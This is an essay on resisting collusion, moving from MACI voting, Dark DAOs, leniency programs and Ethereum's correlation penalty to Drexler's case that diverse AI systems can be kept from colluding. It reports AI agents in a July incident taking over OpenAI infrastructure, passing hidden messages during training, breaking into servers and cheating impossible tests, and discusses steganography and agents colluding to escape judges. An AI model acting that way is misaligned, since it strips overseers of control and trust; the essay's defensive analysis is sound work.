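Newer designs are meant to work without a single coordinator. Buterin has endorsed one called Interfold, which AMBCrypto's *Vitalik highlights new infrastructure for private onchain voting and auctions* links to his work on MACI. Interfold still relies on a committee, and The Defiant reports that for now it can only count votes by adding them together.

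In his original proposal, Buterin listed a more serious problem, trusted hardware, as unsolved. Trusted hardware is a chip that runs a program its owner cannot tamper with, and it can prove to a stranger which program it is running. Suppose Carla creates her key inside such a chip, using a program that Ann supplies. The program votes as Ann asks and never replaces the key with one that Ann doesn't know. Carla can no longer cheat, and Ann can verify this, so Ann can again buy Carla's vote for $10.

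Hacking Distributed gave the name Dark DAO to a secret cartel that buys votes in this way. Possibly nobody, not even its founder, would know how many members it had or how much money they had pledged. It could gather votes quietly and act only once it had enough, so failed attempts might never be discovered. Someone could even use one to buy votes for a rival in order to discredit the rival's victory.

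Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built the first working Dark DAO. They consider Dark DAOs a realistic future threat but not a current one, because a few large holders still decide many DAO votes and a briber can target them without organizing thousands of voters. They also proved, under simplified assumptions, that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as power spreads among more voters, so adding participants may not be enough to prevent collusion.

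Buterin suggested a test to catch voters whose keys are locked inside a chip. The voter splits her private key into two numbers that add up to it, puts each in an envelope, and publishes coded versions that let a verifier check the sum. The verifier then opens one envelope, and the number inside reveals nothing about the key by itself. Someone who doesn't know the key can fill only one envelope correctly, so the test catches a cheat half the time. Repeating it with fresh numbers makes cheating less likely to succeed, but voters have to turn up in person.

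### What happened when people used MACI

Organisers have used MACI mainly for quadratic funding, in which a central fund adds to people's donations and favours projects with many small donors. Such rounds are a natural target for bribery. In one round on the platform clr.fund, PSE counted 5,944 contributors who gave about $35,000. The Ethereum Foundation added $257,200, an average of more than seven dollars for each dollar donated.

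Accounts of later rounds mostly describe practical difficulties. PSE judged that a vote at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, was a success, although the voting method confused some users. *GG24 Privacy Round Retrospective* (Guilding, 2025) describes a round with 93 projects and 7,427 votes, in which technical faults forced the organisers to set up the contracts again at the last minute. Guilding, a member of the MACI team, credits private voting with preventing manipulation but does not measure the effect.

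*Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu's Second Set of QF Rounds* compares funding rounds for the same community, Zuzalu, first with public votes and then with MACI. One measure was how much donations varied each day, on the theory that people acting on a shared instruction tend to give similar amounts. For technology projects, this variation rose from 1.25 to 1.73 under MACI, but the difference was not statistically significant. For events, it fell from 1.87 to 1.48 in one MACI round and 1.79 in another. Pairs of donors who backed the same projects were about as common as before in the technology round and more common in one of the events rounds. People made far fewer accusations of kickbacks under MACI, but a clearer agreement on acceptable behaviour may partly explain that.

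This is weak evidence either way. The rounds offered different projects, and nobody knew how much collusion there was to begin with. Donors to an event in Berlin might all give to the same project simply because they live there.

The analysis gives a plausible reason why MACI may have changed little. MACI stops a program from checking votes and paying for them, but it can't stop friends from voting for each other's projects, since they trust each other without receipts. To counter such groups, Gitcoin, which organised the MACI rounds, gives less matching money to projects whose donors all support the same things.

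Adoption has been slower than the developers hoped. MACI's roadmap set a goal of use by several DAOs in 2025 and in national elections by 2030, but PSE's review found no strong demand from DAOs. Of the twelve systems it assessed, only four fully prevent voters from proving how they voted. Shutter's shielded voting, which more than 850 DAOs have used, is not one of them. It hides votes only until voting closes, so a briber can check them afterwards.

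Many members of DAOs like public votes because they can follow the experts they trust. Public votes can also help honest members organise. In 2024, members of Compound, a lending project, called on others during a vote to oppose a malicious proposal. PSE considers such cases too rare to justify public voting, but this one is an example of the honest counter-coordination that Buterin wanted to protect.

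### Paying people to inform

Secret ballots make it hard for colluders to verify that a partner kept a promise, and rewards for informers give that partner a reason to break it. Buterin's 2020 essay recommended both, according to *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi*.

The deposit in MACI works partly as a reward for informers. If Carla gives Ann her private key, Ann can expose her and keep the deposit, so Carla has to trust the person bribing her. PSE suggests a related method for committees whose members each hold part of a decryption key. If members colluded to misuse their parts, the system would produce evidence identifying them, and they would lose their deposits.

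Ethereum also pays for reports of misconduct by validators. A validator who signs two conflicting entries creates evidence against themselves, because anyone can check the signatures. When another validator adds this evidence to the record, Ethereum confiscates part of the offender's deposit and pays a reward. The reward was 1/512 of the offender's deposit until an upgrade in 2025 cut it to 1/4,096. In practice it goes to the validator who adds the evidence, who may not be the person who found it. The reward is too small to tempt anyone to leave a profitable conspiracy, but it does compensate for the effort of submitting proof. This method can't catch validators who privately agree to leave someone's transactions out of the record, because they sign nothing contradictory.

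Competition law has relied on informers for decades. In 1978, the US Department of Justice introduced leniency for companies that confess to taking part in a cartel. In 1993, it made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel before an investigation began, provided the company met certain conditions. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

Suppose two companies each earn an extra $3 million from a cartel, and each faces a $10 million fine if the authorities find out. Without leniency, confessing guarantees the fine, so both keep quiet. If the first to confess escapes the fine but gives up the $3 million, confessing becomes the better choice for a company that puts the chance of discovery above 30%, because the expected fine is then more than $3 million. That chance includes the possibility that its partner confesses first, and the partner is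 making the same calculation. A little suspicion can therefore end the cartel, even if the authorities know nothing about it.

Leniency could also encourage cartels, because companies may join one expecting to confess later and avoid the fine. Limiting the full benefit to the first company to confess reduces this risk, since no member can count on being first. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller studied 20 years of American cases and estimated that the policy raised the cartel detection rate by 62% and lowered the formation rate by 59%. These figures depend on a model because nobody can count undetected cartels. But discoveries rose soon after the change in 1993 and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the authorities first caught more cartels and then had fewer left to catch.

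### Secret votes and reports among AI agents

Press reports on Buterin's 2026 proposal don't explain how secret ballots or rewards for informers would work among AI agents. The following uses are illustrations and don't come from Buterin or Drexler.

Suppose a developer asks five agents to vote on whether code written by a sixth is safe to run. If all the agents can see the votes, the sixth agent can offer to approve the reviewers' own code in return for their approval. If only the overseer sees the votes, the sixth agent can't tell who kept the bargain. Publishing the exact total would sometimes reveal how everyone voted, as when the result is five to nil, so the overseer should announce only whether the code passed.

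A channel for reporting misconduct could follow the same principle. A developer could give every agent a private line to an overseer, which the objectors in July lacked. Other agents could neither read the messages nor verify what an agent had sent. If only informers used the line, using it would give them away, so every agent would have to send a message of the same length at fixed times, even with nothing to report. Automatic key changes in MACI provide cover in a similar way. The overseer might also have to wait before acting on a report, so that the timing did not expose the informer.

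The agents must also be unable to prove that they have not reported anyone. If a coalition could demand each member's complete activity log, the log would show that the member was loyal, as the chip does in a Dark DAO. Keeping logs from other agents is therefore as important as keeping the reports private.

Rewards are harder to design. Many of the July agents were stuck on impossible tasks and wanted to pass a test, so the developer could have given full marks for an honest report that a task was impossible. A rule modelled on cartel leniency might give full marks to the first member of a group to report cheating and none to the others, but an agent could then gain by inventing accusations. The overseer would have to investigate each report, because it doesn't prove guilt in the way that two conflicting signatures prove a validator's. Such offers would also do little to divide agents that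 share a goal, much as MACI does little to divide friends. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents report each other.

These examples keep votes and reports secret from other agents but let the overseer read everything, as the coordinator can in MACI. Voters have good reason to dislike that arrangement, and the designers of newer voting systems are trying to remove it. An AI developer would want to keep it, because encryption that hid messages from the overseer would also let colluding agents plan in secret. PSE suggests that ordinary voters could keep their choices private while delegates, who vote on behalf of other people, vote in public. AI agents also act on behalf of others, so they have a weaker claim to privacy than ordinary voters do.

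Giving one overseer access to everything gives agents a reason to break into its records, where they could find out who had voted against them and who had informed. In July, agents took over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, so a developer who relied on secret reports would have to store them on machines the agents could not reach.

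## How penalties for failing together and the right to split off deter collusion

Secret ballots and rewards for informers make the members of a coalition doubt one another. Another deterrent is Ethereum's fine, which grows with the number of validators who break the rules at about the same time. A validator who cheats alone loses very little, but one who joins a large enough coalition loses the whole deposit.

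### The correlation penalty

Ethereum slashes validators who sign contradictory entries. Under the current rules, in Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, an offender first loses 1/4,096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ether (Ethereum's currency) from a standard deposit of 32. A second fine, the correlation penalty, follows about 18 days later. To set it, the software adds up the deposits of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offender's own slashing, a window of about 36 days. It divides the sum by all the deposits on Ethereum and multiplies the result by three. The offender loses that fraction of the deposit, up to the whole amount:

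| Share of all deposits slashed in the window | Loss from a deposit of 32 ether |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0096 |
| 1% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 32 |

The multiplier of three makes the fine reach 100% at the point where the worst attack becomes possible. Ethereum treats an entry as final once validators with two thirds of all deposits have confirmed it. To make two contradictory entries final, attackers need two such majorities, so validators with at least a third of all deposits must have signed both entries.

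Under this rule, if a coalition doubles in size, each member loses twice as much, so the combined loss quadruples. Bribery also becomes more expensive because, as *STAKESURE* (2024) points out, a bribed validator loses the deposit if the attack fails, so the bribe has to make up for that risk. Validators have deposited roughly 40 million ether, so an outsider trying to bribe a third of them would need to back the promise with more than 13 million ether.

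Ethereum bases the penalty on how much went wrong at once, so nobody has to prove that the offenders had an agreement, as a competition authority must when three sellers charge similar prices. The rule therefore also penalises honest validators who share a fault, which gives them a reason to avoid sharing one. If a bug makes every copy of a program sign contradictory entries, each validator using it loses 60% of its deposit when the program's users hold 20% of all deposits, but only 3% when they hold 1%. The same arithmetic favours small operators over large ones, and an owner gains nothing by splitting a large holding into many accounts that would all fail together.

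Criminals can also use heavy penalties to threaten people. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) describes an attacker who can force the slashing of someone else's validators and uses this for extortion.

### Whom Ethereum has punished

By mid-2026 Ethereum had slashed 573 validators in 151 events, according to Rated's *Slashings*. Most of the offenders seem to have been careless rather than dishonest. In eth2book's *Slashing*, Ben Edgington traces almost every case to an operator who ran the same validator on two machines, perhaps as a backup, so that the two copies contradicted each other. The one exception he mentions is a validator who attacked a relay, which is a service that passes batches of entries to validators.

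The larger incidents fit this description. In February 2021 a technical fault cost the company Staked about 18 ether across 75 validators, according to The Block's *Seventy-five Eth2 validators got slashed this week* (2021). Bitcoin Suisse had nearly 100 validators slashed within two hours in November 2023. In September 2025 the company Ankr had 39 validators slashed after it mistakenly started a second copy of them during maintenance, according to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025).

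None of these groups was big enough for the correlation penalty to matter. Until 2025 the software rounded the penalty down to a whole number of ether, so even the 0.96 ether in the table would have become zero. Edgington reports that nobody had ever paid a correlation penalty under that rule. The 2025 upgrade removed the rounding and cut the initial fine from 1/32 of the deposit to 1/4,096, leaving nearly all of the punishment to the correlation penalty. Even so, if Ethereum slashed 40 standard validators together today, each would lose only about 0.003 ether (less than $10) to the correlation penalty.

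The record therefore can't show whether the penalty deters collusion. The threat of losing everything may have kept coalitions from forming, or perhaps nobody has wanted to attack Ethereum in this way. Ethereum may not even catch most offenders. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that validators reported 81% of the punished violations within ten slots, or about two minutes, but that figure excludes violations that escaped punishment. *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* (He and Li, 2022) estimated that more than 75% of punishable actions went unpunished, but left open whether software bugs explained the figure.

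### Buterin's proposal for ordinary faults

A penalty that applies only in an extreme attack may have little effect on how people set up their machines. In March 2024, Buterin therefore proposed extending penalties for failing together to everyday faults, in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*. Validators have to confirm the state of the record about every six minutes, and nearly all of them occasionally miss a turn. The existing penalty for a miss is small and is the same whether a validator fails alone or with thousands of others.

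Buterin first checked whether validators with the same owner tend to fail together. He took groups with a known owner, such as the exchange Coinbase, and counted how often two validators in a group failed at the same moment. For comparison, he built artificial groups by replacing each validator with a random one that failed about as often. Brief glitches coincided 14.9 million times in the real groups and 8.4 million times in the artificial ones, or 78% more often in the real groups. For longer outages the difference was only about 7%. An owner who runs many validators on one computer or internet connection would produce this pattern without intending to collude.

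He suggests multiplying the usual penalty by the ratio of failures at each moment to the recent average, with the ratio capped at four. When a large owner's connection drops, that alone raises the number of failures and therefore the penalty, whereas a small owner's outage barely affects either.

The effect was modest in Buterin's simulation, however. Relative to their size, owners of 10 to 300 validators pay about 1.4 times as much in penalties as the largest owners because they fail more often. Buterin wrote that his rule would reduce this ratio to about 1.3, but his printed totals show a smaller drop, from 1.42 to 1.40. Under a stricter definition of failure, the ratio fell from 1.17 to 1.10.

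People who run validators raised practical objections. One, who works from home, argued that a large company saves more on engineering than on hardware, since it can write its monitoring and repair tools once and copy them to any number of independent sites. Another noted that validators in Latin America and Africa already miss turns regularly because of their location, so the rule could discourage people from running validators there.

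Buterin conceded that a company could spread its machines around and still control all of them. He thought it very hard, perhaps impossible, for Ethereum's rules to reward independent control. His proposal would only make large operations somewhat more expensive. This seriously limits its use against collusion, because a hundred separate machines with one owner may never fail together by accident but will still all vote as the owner wants.

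dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, turned the idea into a formal proposal, with Buterin as a co-author. They note that validators who go offline together pay nothing extra until they hold more than a third of all deposits. Past that point Ethereum begins to drain the deposits of everyone offline. When they replayed four past outages, the original version of their rule would have raised penalties by only 1% to 16%.

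A 2026 revision is much harsher. If validators with 10% of all deposits suddenly go offline, each at first pays about 78 times the usual penalty. The multiplier then falls so that small operators, who often take longer to make repairs, don't bear most of the cost. In December 2025, a fault in Prysm, a program many validators use, contributed to an outage among validators with 29.8% of all deposits. Under the revised rule, those validators would have paid about 45 times as much as they did, or nearly five days' earnings.

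*EF Protocol* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) recommended leaving the proposal out of a planned upgrade called Hegotá because it adds complexity and is not a priority. *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) now lists it among the changes declined for that upgrade.

### Making voters pay for what they support

Buterin's call for "skin in the game" applies similar reasoning to votes. Suppose 100 people own equal shares of a $1 million fund, and Ann proposes that the fund pay her everything. If the proposal passes, everyone loses $10,000, however they voted. A member who sees a 2% chance of casting the deciding vote expects to lose only $200 by supporting Ann, so a $300 bribe is enough, and Ann can buy 51 votes for $15,300.

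Now suppose that each supporter also forfeits a $20,000 deposit if the decision turns out to be theft. Ann then has to offer more than $20,000 a vote, or over $1.02 million in all, which is more than she can steal. Deposits of $10,000 would be too small, because the bribes would cost little more than half of what she gains.

Voters on blockchains have sometimes been offered rewards for colluding. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes a 2021 attempt to take over Venus, a lending project, through a proposal whose author promised its supporters tokens worth $29 million.

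A buyer who can sell quickly also avoids much of the loss from a bad decision. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) identified 29 accounts behind the votes for one proposal in a 2024 dispute at Compound. None had taken part in Compound's governance before, and they had received 563,790 tokens through four exchanges. To make such voters liable, a project would have to lock up their tokens until the effects of the vote were clear.

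Someone must also decide whether a result was bad. Two contradictory signatures prove misconduct, but a failed investment may have been a sensible risk. If voters are penalized for every failure, they will reject anything uncertain, and if a committee judges their motives, someone can bribe the committee instead. Liability also conflicts with secret voting, since someone has to know how each person voted.

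### Leaving with the record

A penalty written into a blockchain's rules is useless if attackers gain enough power to change the rules. Honest participants can then split off, or fork. Because many people hold a full copy of the record, a group can choose a point before the attack, cancel the attackers' holdings and continue from there under its own rules. The attackers still control the old version, but what they paid for is nearly worthless if users leave.

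Helius calls this "social slashing" in its account of Solana, another blockchain, which has relied on the threat of a fork instead of automatic fines. People can judge cases that the rules don't cover, but they have to organise outside the blockchain, and they can act only once the damage has begun. Solana had never slashed anyone this way when Helius wrote.

Forks also settle honest disagreements, but they divide the community. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) gives the example of Bitcoin Cash, which separated from Bitcoin over planned upgrades. Ethereum forked to undo the theft from the DAO. Some users thought nobody should rewrite the record, even to reverse a theft, and continued the old version as Ethereum Classic.

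### Steem and Hive

The best-known use of a fork against a takeover comes from Steem, a blockchain for a social network that paid its writers. Token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to run the blockchain, with votes weighted by their holdings. In early 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company that had developed Steem. The purchase gave him 65 million tokens and about 20% of the vote, according to Modern Consensus' *Huobi, Binance Steemed at Justin Sun Hive Takeover*. *SoK* puts the holding at 30% of all tokens.

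On 24 February the witnesses changed the rules so that these tokens could not vote. A week later, three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, turned more than 42 million tokens into voting power without asking the customers whose tokens they held. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that these votes helped Sun's side replace all 20 witnesses and restore its own voting rights.

Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes the next day. The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020) reported that several Steemit employees had resigned, including the lead blockchain developer. On 17 March leading developers and users announced a fork called Hive, and Cryptonewz's *Steem Hard Forks Today Over Fears of Justin Sun Power Grab* (2020) gave its launch date as 20 March. Hive copied Steem's record, and its backers planned to give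 new tokens to holders of the old ones, excluding the 65 million that had come with Steemit.

The fork got the community away from Sun within three weeks, but it split one network in two and left the original behind. It also depended on Binance and Huobi, which backed Hive after helping with the takeover. Sun also had a reasonable complaint. He said he was protecting private property, and the witnesses had blocked the tokens he bought from voting before he used them to take control. The power to cancel an attacker's holdings can also be used against an unpopular member.

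Hive did not fix the concentration of power that had made Steem easy to capture. A year before the takeover, *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had found that the witnesses seldom changed and that a few large holders might control their seats. Hive removed Sun's tokens but copied everyone else's balances, so the inequality among the other holders remained. Removing his tokens also did not prevent an exchange from voting with its customers' deposits in future.

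### How concentrated power remains

Large operators still run much of Ethereum. In mid-2026, Rated counted 76,780 validators run by Binance and 63,487 by Coinbase. At 32 ether each, those validators would hold about 6% and 5% of all deposits, but the true shares could be higher because a validator may now hold up to 2,048 ether. Figment (2026), a company that runs validators for others, reported a share of 5.8%. Six operators of that size would together hold more than a third of all deposits.

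One company's decision can therefore delay withdrawals for everyone. In 2026 the wallet provider MetaMask withdrew 17,000 validators with over 523,000 ether after a security incident. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* reports that the wait to withdraw a deposit rose from three and a half days to almost two weeks.

Shared software is also a danger. The Prysm outage came within four percentage points of the one-third threshold at which Ethereum can no longer finalize entries. A critic in the discussion of *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* had already pointed out that the existing penalty for outages above that threshold is huge but has done little to diversify software. The critic added that an exchange holding 90% of the deposits could spread them among many operators and still be a single owner.

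Others in the discussion defended large operators. A professional team can run several programs side by side, switch between them when one fails, and respond at any hour, while someone at home may not look into a fault until the weekend. Buterin's figures support this, since small owners failed more often. Several operators can also share control of one validator, so that no single operator can sign for it. These are good arguments about reliability, but a few reliable companies can still collude more easily than thousands of hobbyists.

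Ethereum's developers have also tried to limit what concentrated power can do. A few specialised companies assemble most batches of entries and could leave someone's transactions out. The main change planned for Hegotá's validator rules would let users get transactions into the record without relying on those companies, making censorship harder even if the companies stayed just as large.

### Withdrawing or replacing an AI model

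None of the following examples comes from Buterin's proposal. They illustrate how a developer might adapt these tools to AI agents.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents on one model. If it catches three of them falsifying records in a month, it stops those three and investigates. If it catches 300, the cause is probably in the model, so it withdraws all 10,000. This rule would give the company a reason to divide its work among several models, just as validators have a reason to choose less common software. Dividing the work would help only if the models did not share the same faults.

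Such a rule could also encourage cover-ups. If agents want their model to stay in use, each has a reason to hide the others' misconduct. The company would have to check whether outsiders or agents on a rival model had provoked the failures to get the model withdrawn, much as an extortionist threatens to have someone's validators slashed.

An agent has no deposit to lose, but after a violation the developer could take away something it needs for its task, such as computing time or permission to use certain tools. This threat would be weak against an agent that had nearly finished or was willing to sacrifice its own task for the group. For larger sums, the company running the agents could put up the deposit and lose more of it when many agents failed together. That would give the company a reason to monitor them, whether or not the agents cared about the money.

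The closest equivalent of a fork is to keep an earlier model that the company can return to. The company would need a copy that the current agents could never have changed, records from before the trouble began, and staff who could run the older model without help from the newer one. It should also practise the switch, since customers may resist giving up a more capable model, just as blockchain users may not follow a fork.

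The earlier model must also predate the cause of the trouble. OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages during training in May, so reverting to a copy from June might not have prevented the July attack.

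## Drexler's argument that AI systems can be kept from colluding

Eric Drexler, whose post prompted Buterin's, puts more weight on how developers divide up the work than on secret ballots, rewards and fines, which influence whether a participant joins a coalition. He would split a large task among AI systems that differ from one another, have opposing jobs and know little about each other, so that they have trouble forming a coalition.

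### From 1990 to the September 2026 post

Around 1990, decades before there were AI systems to try the idea on, Drexler told Marvin Minsky how people might get reliable answers about AI safety from AI systems they did not trust, by having varied systems check each other. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired Drexler's doctoral committee (Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence*, conference talk, 2018). In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler recalls that Minsky urged him to publish the idea and says he regrets any confusion the delay may have caused.

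Drexler published the full argument almost thirty years later in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report with the same title as the talk. He objected that researchers usually picture advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea they took from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He preferred to think of many systems doing separate tasks, which Clark describes as an "ecology". Section 20 of the report deals with collusion.

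In 2022 Drexler republished that section online with an afterword. He complained that many researchers dismiss using several systems because they assume that very capable systems would inevitably collude and act as one. He called this view "quite wrong" and thought it had drawn attention away from promising approaches. His 2025 essay extended the argument from systems that answer questions to systems that plan and carry out projects.

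According to *Buterin'den yapay zeka güvenliği için kripto önerisi*, Drexler reported in his September 2026 post on the July attack that a monitoring system added later had reduced objectionable behaviour more than a hundredfold. The figure is hard to interpret because the article does not explain what behaviour was counted. The article concludes that monitors should be able to stop a process as well as raise an alarm.

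The article gives no source for its list of things that help AI systems collude (shared goals, unlimited communication and memory). Everything on the list appears in Drexler's 2019 report, as do two of the article's three remedies, so he is the most likely source. The third remedy, separate monitors with the power to intervene, goes somewhat further than the report, which relied on critics to expose bad answers. People can ignore a bad answer once a critic has exposed it, but someone has to stop an agent that is breaking into another company's servers.

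### Dividing up the work

Drexler calls his arrangement an "agency architecture", and elsewhere an "open agency". Suppose a city wants new flood defences. Several AI models would compete to write plans and to criticise each other's. City officials would choose a plan, advised by other systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents would carry it out in small steps, competing to deliver reliable work on time and within budget. Separate systems would monitor spending, progress and compliance with the law, and report to the officials, who could revise the plan.

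Large human organisations already work roughly like this, and they achieve things no single person could. Drexler thinks the same structure could let people use superintelligent abilities without having to build or trust "a superintelligent AI".

Drexler argues that safety does not require a guarantee that a single superintelligent AI will behave well, because people can organise the same abilities in another way. Such a guarantee would also not be enough, because someone incompetent or malicious could still build a dangerous system. He still calls further progress in alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match what people want, extraordinarily important. His scheme benefits from it, since a group of critics is more useful if at least some of them are honest.

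The 2019 argument is narrower and concerns "oracles", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for AI systems that answer questions without acting in the world. It also assumes that developers can control what information the systems receive in training and in use. Both assumptions are harder to make about agents with a command line, such as the July agents, which got onto the internet.

### The conditions that make collusion fragile

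Drexler lists six conditions that help collusion and six opposite conditions that disrupt it:

| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants |
| The scheme works even if some refuse | The scheme fails unless everyone joins |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposing goals |
| Anyone can communicate with anyone | Information passes through a few narrow channels |
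| Repeated decisions, with visible actions | One-off decisions that others can barely observe |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants lack shared knowledge of their situation |

The first two belong together because each extra participant might refuse or inform, but this matters only if one refusal can spoil the scheme. In the 2022 discussion, a reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a coup is easier to organise in a large one. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people. Both can be right, because a coup needs only enough plotters to seize power, whereas a cover-up may need everyone's silence. Drexler's design aims for the second situation. Many critics examine each answer, and any one of them might expose a lie, which the agents that objected in July had no power to do.

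Diversity among AI systems discourages collusion. If a developer trains one system to propose answers and rewards another for finding faults in them, the second loses reward whenever it hides a fault. Systems trained differently are also less likely to share a forbidden goal. Drexler thinks developers would choose this arrangement anyway, because competing proposals improve the answers and independent auditors catch mistakes.

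Colluders also have to agree on what to do. If a proposer can send a critic only a finished answer, and the critic can send only its verdict to a human, they have little opportunity to do so. Drexler adds that computers don't need to give AI systems access to a shared clock, and that leaving it out makes results easier to reproduce. Without a clock, the systems would also find it harder to act at the same moment. Even a narrow channel may not be safe, because a system might hide a message in ordinary-looking text, a practice called steganography. Drexler acknowledged this problem in 2022 but left open how to train systems not to do it.

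Memory helps participants collude because it lets them reward loyalty and punish betrayal. If Ann approves Ben's faulty work today, he can approve hers tomorrow, and if he refuses, she can stop helping him. They can't make that bargain if neither remembers the other and each decision stands alone. A fixed model that handles each problem with no memory of earlier ones is in this position. It also gives more consistent results, which is Drexler's practical reason for using one.

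The last condition concerns what the systems know about their circumstances. A proposer considering a lie needs to know whether another system will check its answer and whether that system would go along with the lie. Developers can withhold this information by training each system mainly on what its task requires.

Drexler considered whether a superintelligent system could work out from very little information that others like it exist and that they would all choose to cooperate without communicating. He answered that such a system would also work out that it faced systems unlike itself, including rivals and hostile judges, and would recognise collusion as risky. This is plausible if the differences are real, but if the supposed rivals have much the same goals, guessing those goals more accurately would make collusion look safer.

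### When silence stops paying

The following example, which is not Drexler's, illustrates how the number of agents affects collusion. Suppose several AI agents have falsified a result together. If all stay silent, they split 1,000 points equally. An agent that reports the others earns 20 points, whatever anyone else does, and a single report leaves the silent agents with nothing. Each agent believes that each of the others has an independent 0.9 probability of staying silent.

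With two agents, silence brings half the prize nine times out of ten, so it is worth 0.9 × 500 = 450 points. With *n* agents, the share is 1,000/*n*, and the other *n* − 1 agents all stay silent with a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* − 1 times:

| Agents | Share of the prize | Chance that all the others stay silent | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| 5 | 200 | 66% | 131 |
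| 10 | 100 | 39% | 39 |
| 14 | 71 | 25% | 18 |
| 20 | 50 | 14% | 6.8 |

With 14 or more agents, silence is worth less than the 20 points for reporting. With 20 agents, reporting is worth almost three times as much as silence, even though each agent still rates any particular partner as 90% reliable.

Having many agents doesn't prevent collusion by itself. If all 20 agents were certain that the others would stay silent, each would get 50 points by staying silent too, and none would gain by reporting. With 20 agents, silence is the better choice whenever each agent thinks every other agent is more than about 95% likely to stay silent, while with two agents the threshold is only 4%. A large group therefore needs much more mutual trust than a pair to collude, and Drexler's other conditions are ways to prevent that trust.

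The result also changes if the scheme can survive some reports. Suppose it succeeds despite up to three reports, and a silent agent's share is still 50 points. The chance that at most three of the other 19 agents report is about 89%, so silence is worth about 44 points, which is again enough to keep the group of 20 colluding. A developer who wants critics to disrupt collusion must therefore make sure that one good report is enough to trigger an investigation.

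Shared goals also weaken the effect of adding more agents. Agents that all want the same outcome do not have to divide it, so each may value success at the full 1,000 points. Staying silent in a group of 20 is then worth about 135 points, and reporting doesn't become the better choice until there are 39 agents. All these figures assume that the agents decide independently, but agents running on the same model may tend to stay silent together.

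### What the argument establishes

Drexler needed only one workable exception to refute his opponents' claim that any group of sufficiently capable AI systems would collude. He therefore did not count it as an objection that some arrangements would fail. To defeat his argument, an opponent would have to show that collusion is inevitable, or nearly so, across all the ways people could combine AI systems.

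The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish everything a company would want to know before relying on such an arrangement. One reader in 2022 pointed out that people have to choose between approaches by how likely they are to work, and that the existence of some safe design doesn't settle that choice. Drexler agreed that people need to weigh such considerations. He added that his approach complements efforts to make each system more trustworthy, so nobody has to choose between them.

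The same reader worried that copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling and that for some purposes a designer should treat them as a single source of information. He thought some restrictions could still work on copies, such as preventing them from sharing anything new. An auditor could also save a copy's state, rerun it many times under altered conditions, and look for signs of deception. For important pairs of roles, such as proposer and critic or actor and auditor, he wanted systems that are not copies of each other.

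Readers also raised practical doubts. Large language models learn from much of the same text, many run on the internet, where communication is hard to restrict, and one large model may outperform a team of small specialised ones. Drexler agreed that each point holds in some cases but thought none very worrying, because a design need not depend on every condition at once.

By 2026 these doubts look stronger. For example, OpenAI's mathematics project depended on agents pooling their work. Agents that work on a task for days also need a record of what they have done, which makes it hard to separate each decision from earlier ones. Drexler called his safer conditions practical and often attractive for other reasons. They may be practical, but developers have strong commercial reasons to build something closer to the first column of his table.

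Drexler has continued to expect specialisation, arguing in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in June 2025 that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role among AI systems. He has also noted that one language model can play many roles when given different instructions, and he finds this a potentially powerful way to assemble a team. But a proposer and a critic made from the same model share a training history, so they meet only part of his diversity condition.

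### A qualified endorsement from davidad

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, finds Drexler's argument convincing but thinks preventing collusion takes careful design and a large ensemble of systems. He wrote the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal for using very capable AI safely by dividing the work among separate components.

Davidad makes an exception for two players with no restrictions on how they interact. His example is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. He thinks the chance that two such debaters collude probably approaches certainty as they become superintelligent. In this case he agrees with Yudkowsky, who replied to Drexler that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all gained by it.

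The silence-or-report example also suggests that collusion is easier between two agents, since they need far less trust than a group of 20. A debate might avoid this problem if one side's gain always exactly equaled the other's loss, because the two sides could not both gain by colluding. But two systems that share the goal of escaping their judge's control can both gain by colluding, whatever the debate's score.

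Davidad also wants to limit what a dishonest system can achieve. He relies on algorithms that use guesses to run faster but still give correct answers when the guesses are bad. Suppose a delivery company wants the shortest route through 50 towns. One method, called branch and bound, sorts the possible routes into groups and discards a group once it has proved that no route in it can beat the best one found so far. An AI could speed up the search by suggesting which groups to examine first. Bad suggestions would slow it down, but the program discards nothing without proof, so a dishonest AI can't make it accept a longer route as the shortest.

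Several AI systems could make suggestions of this kind, and davidad thinks they would struggle to use them to coordinate or to gain power in the outside world. The method doesn't require predicting whether the systems will betray each other, but it works only where a program can check the result. A program might prove that a particular wall can withstand a particular load, but it can't prove that a flood defence plan is the best one for a city.

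### Where Drexler and Buterin part

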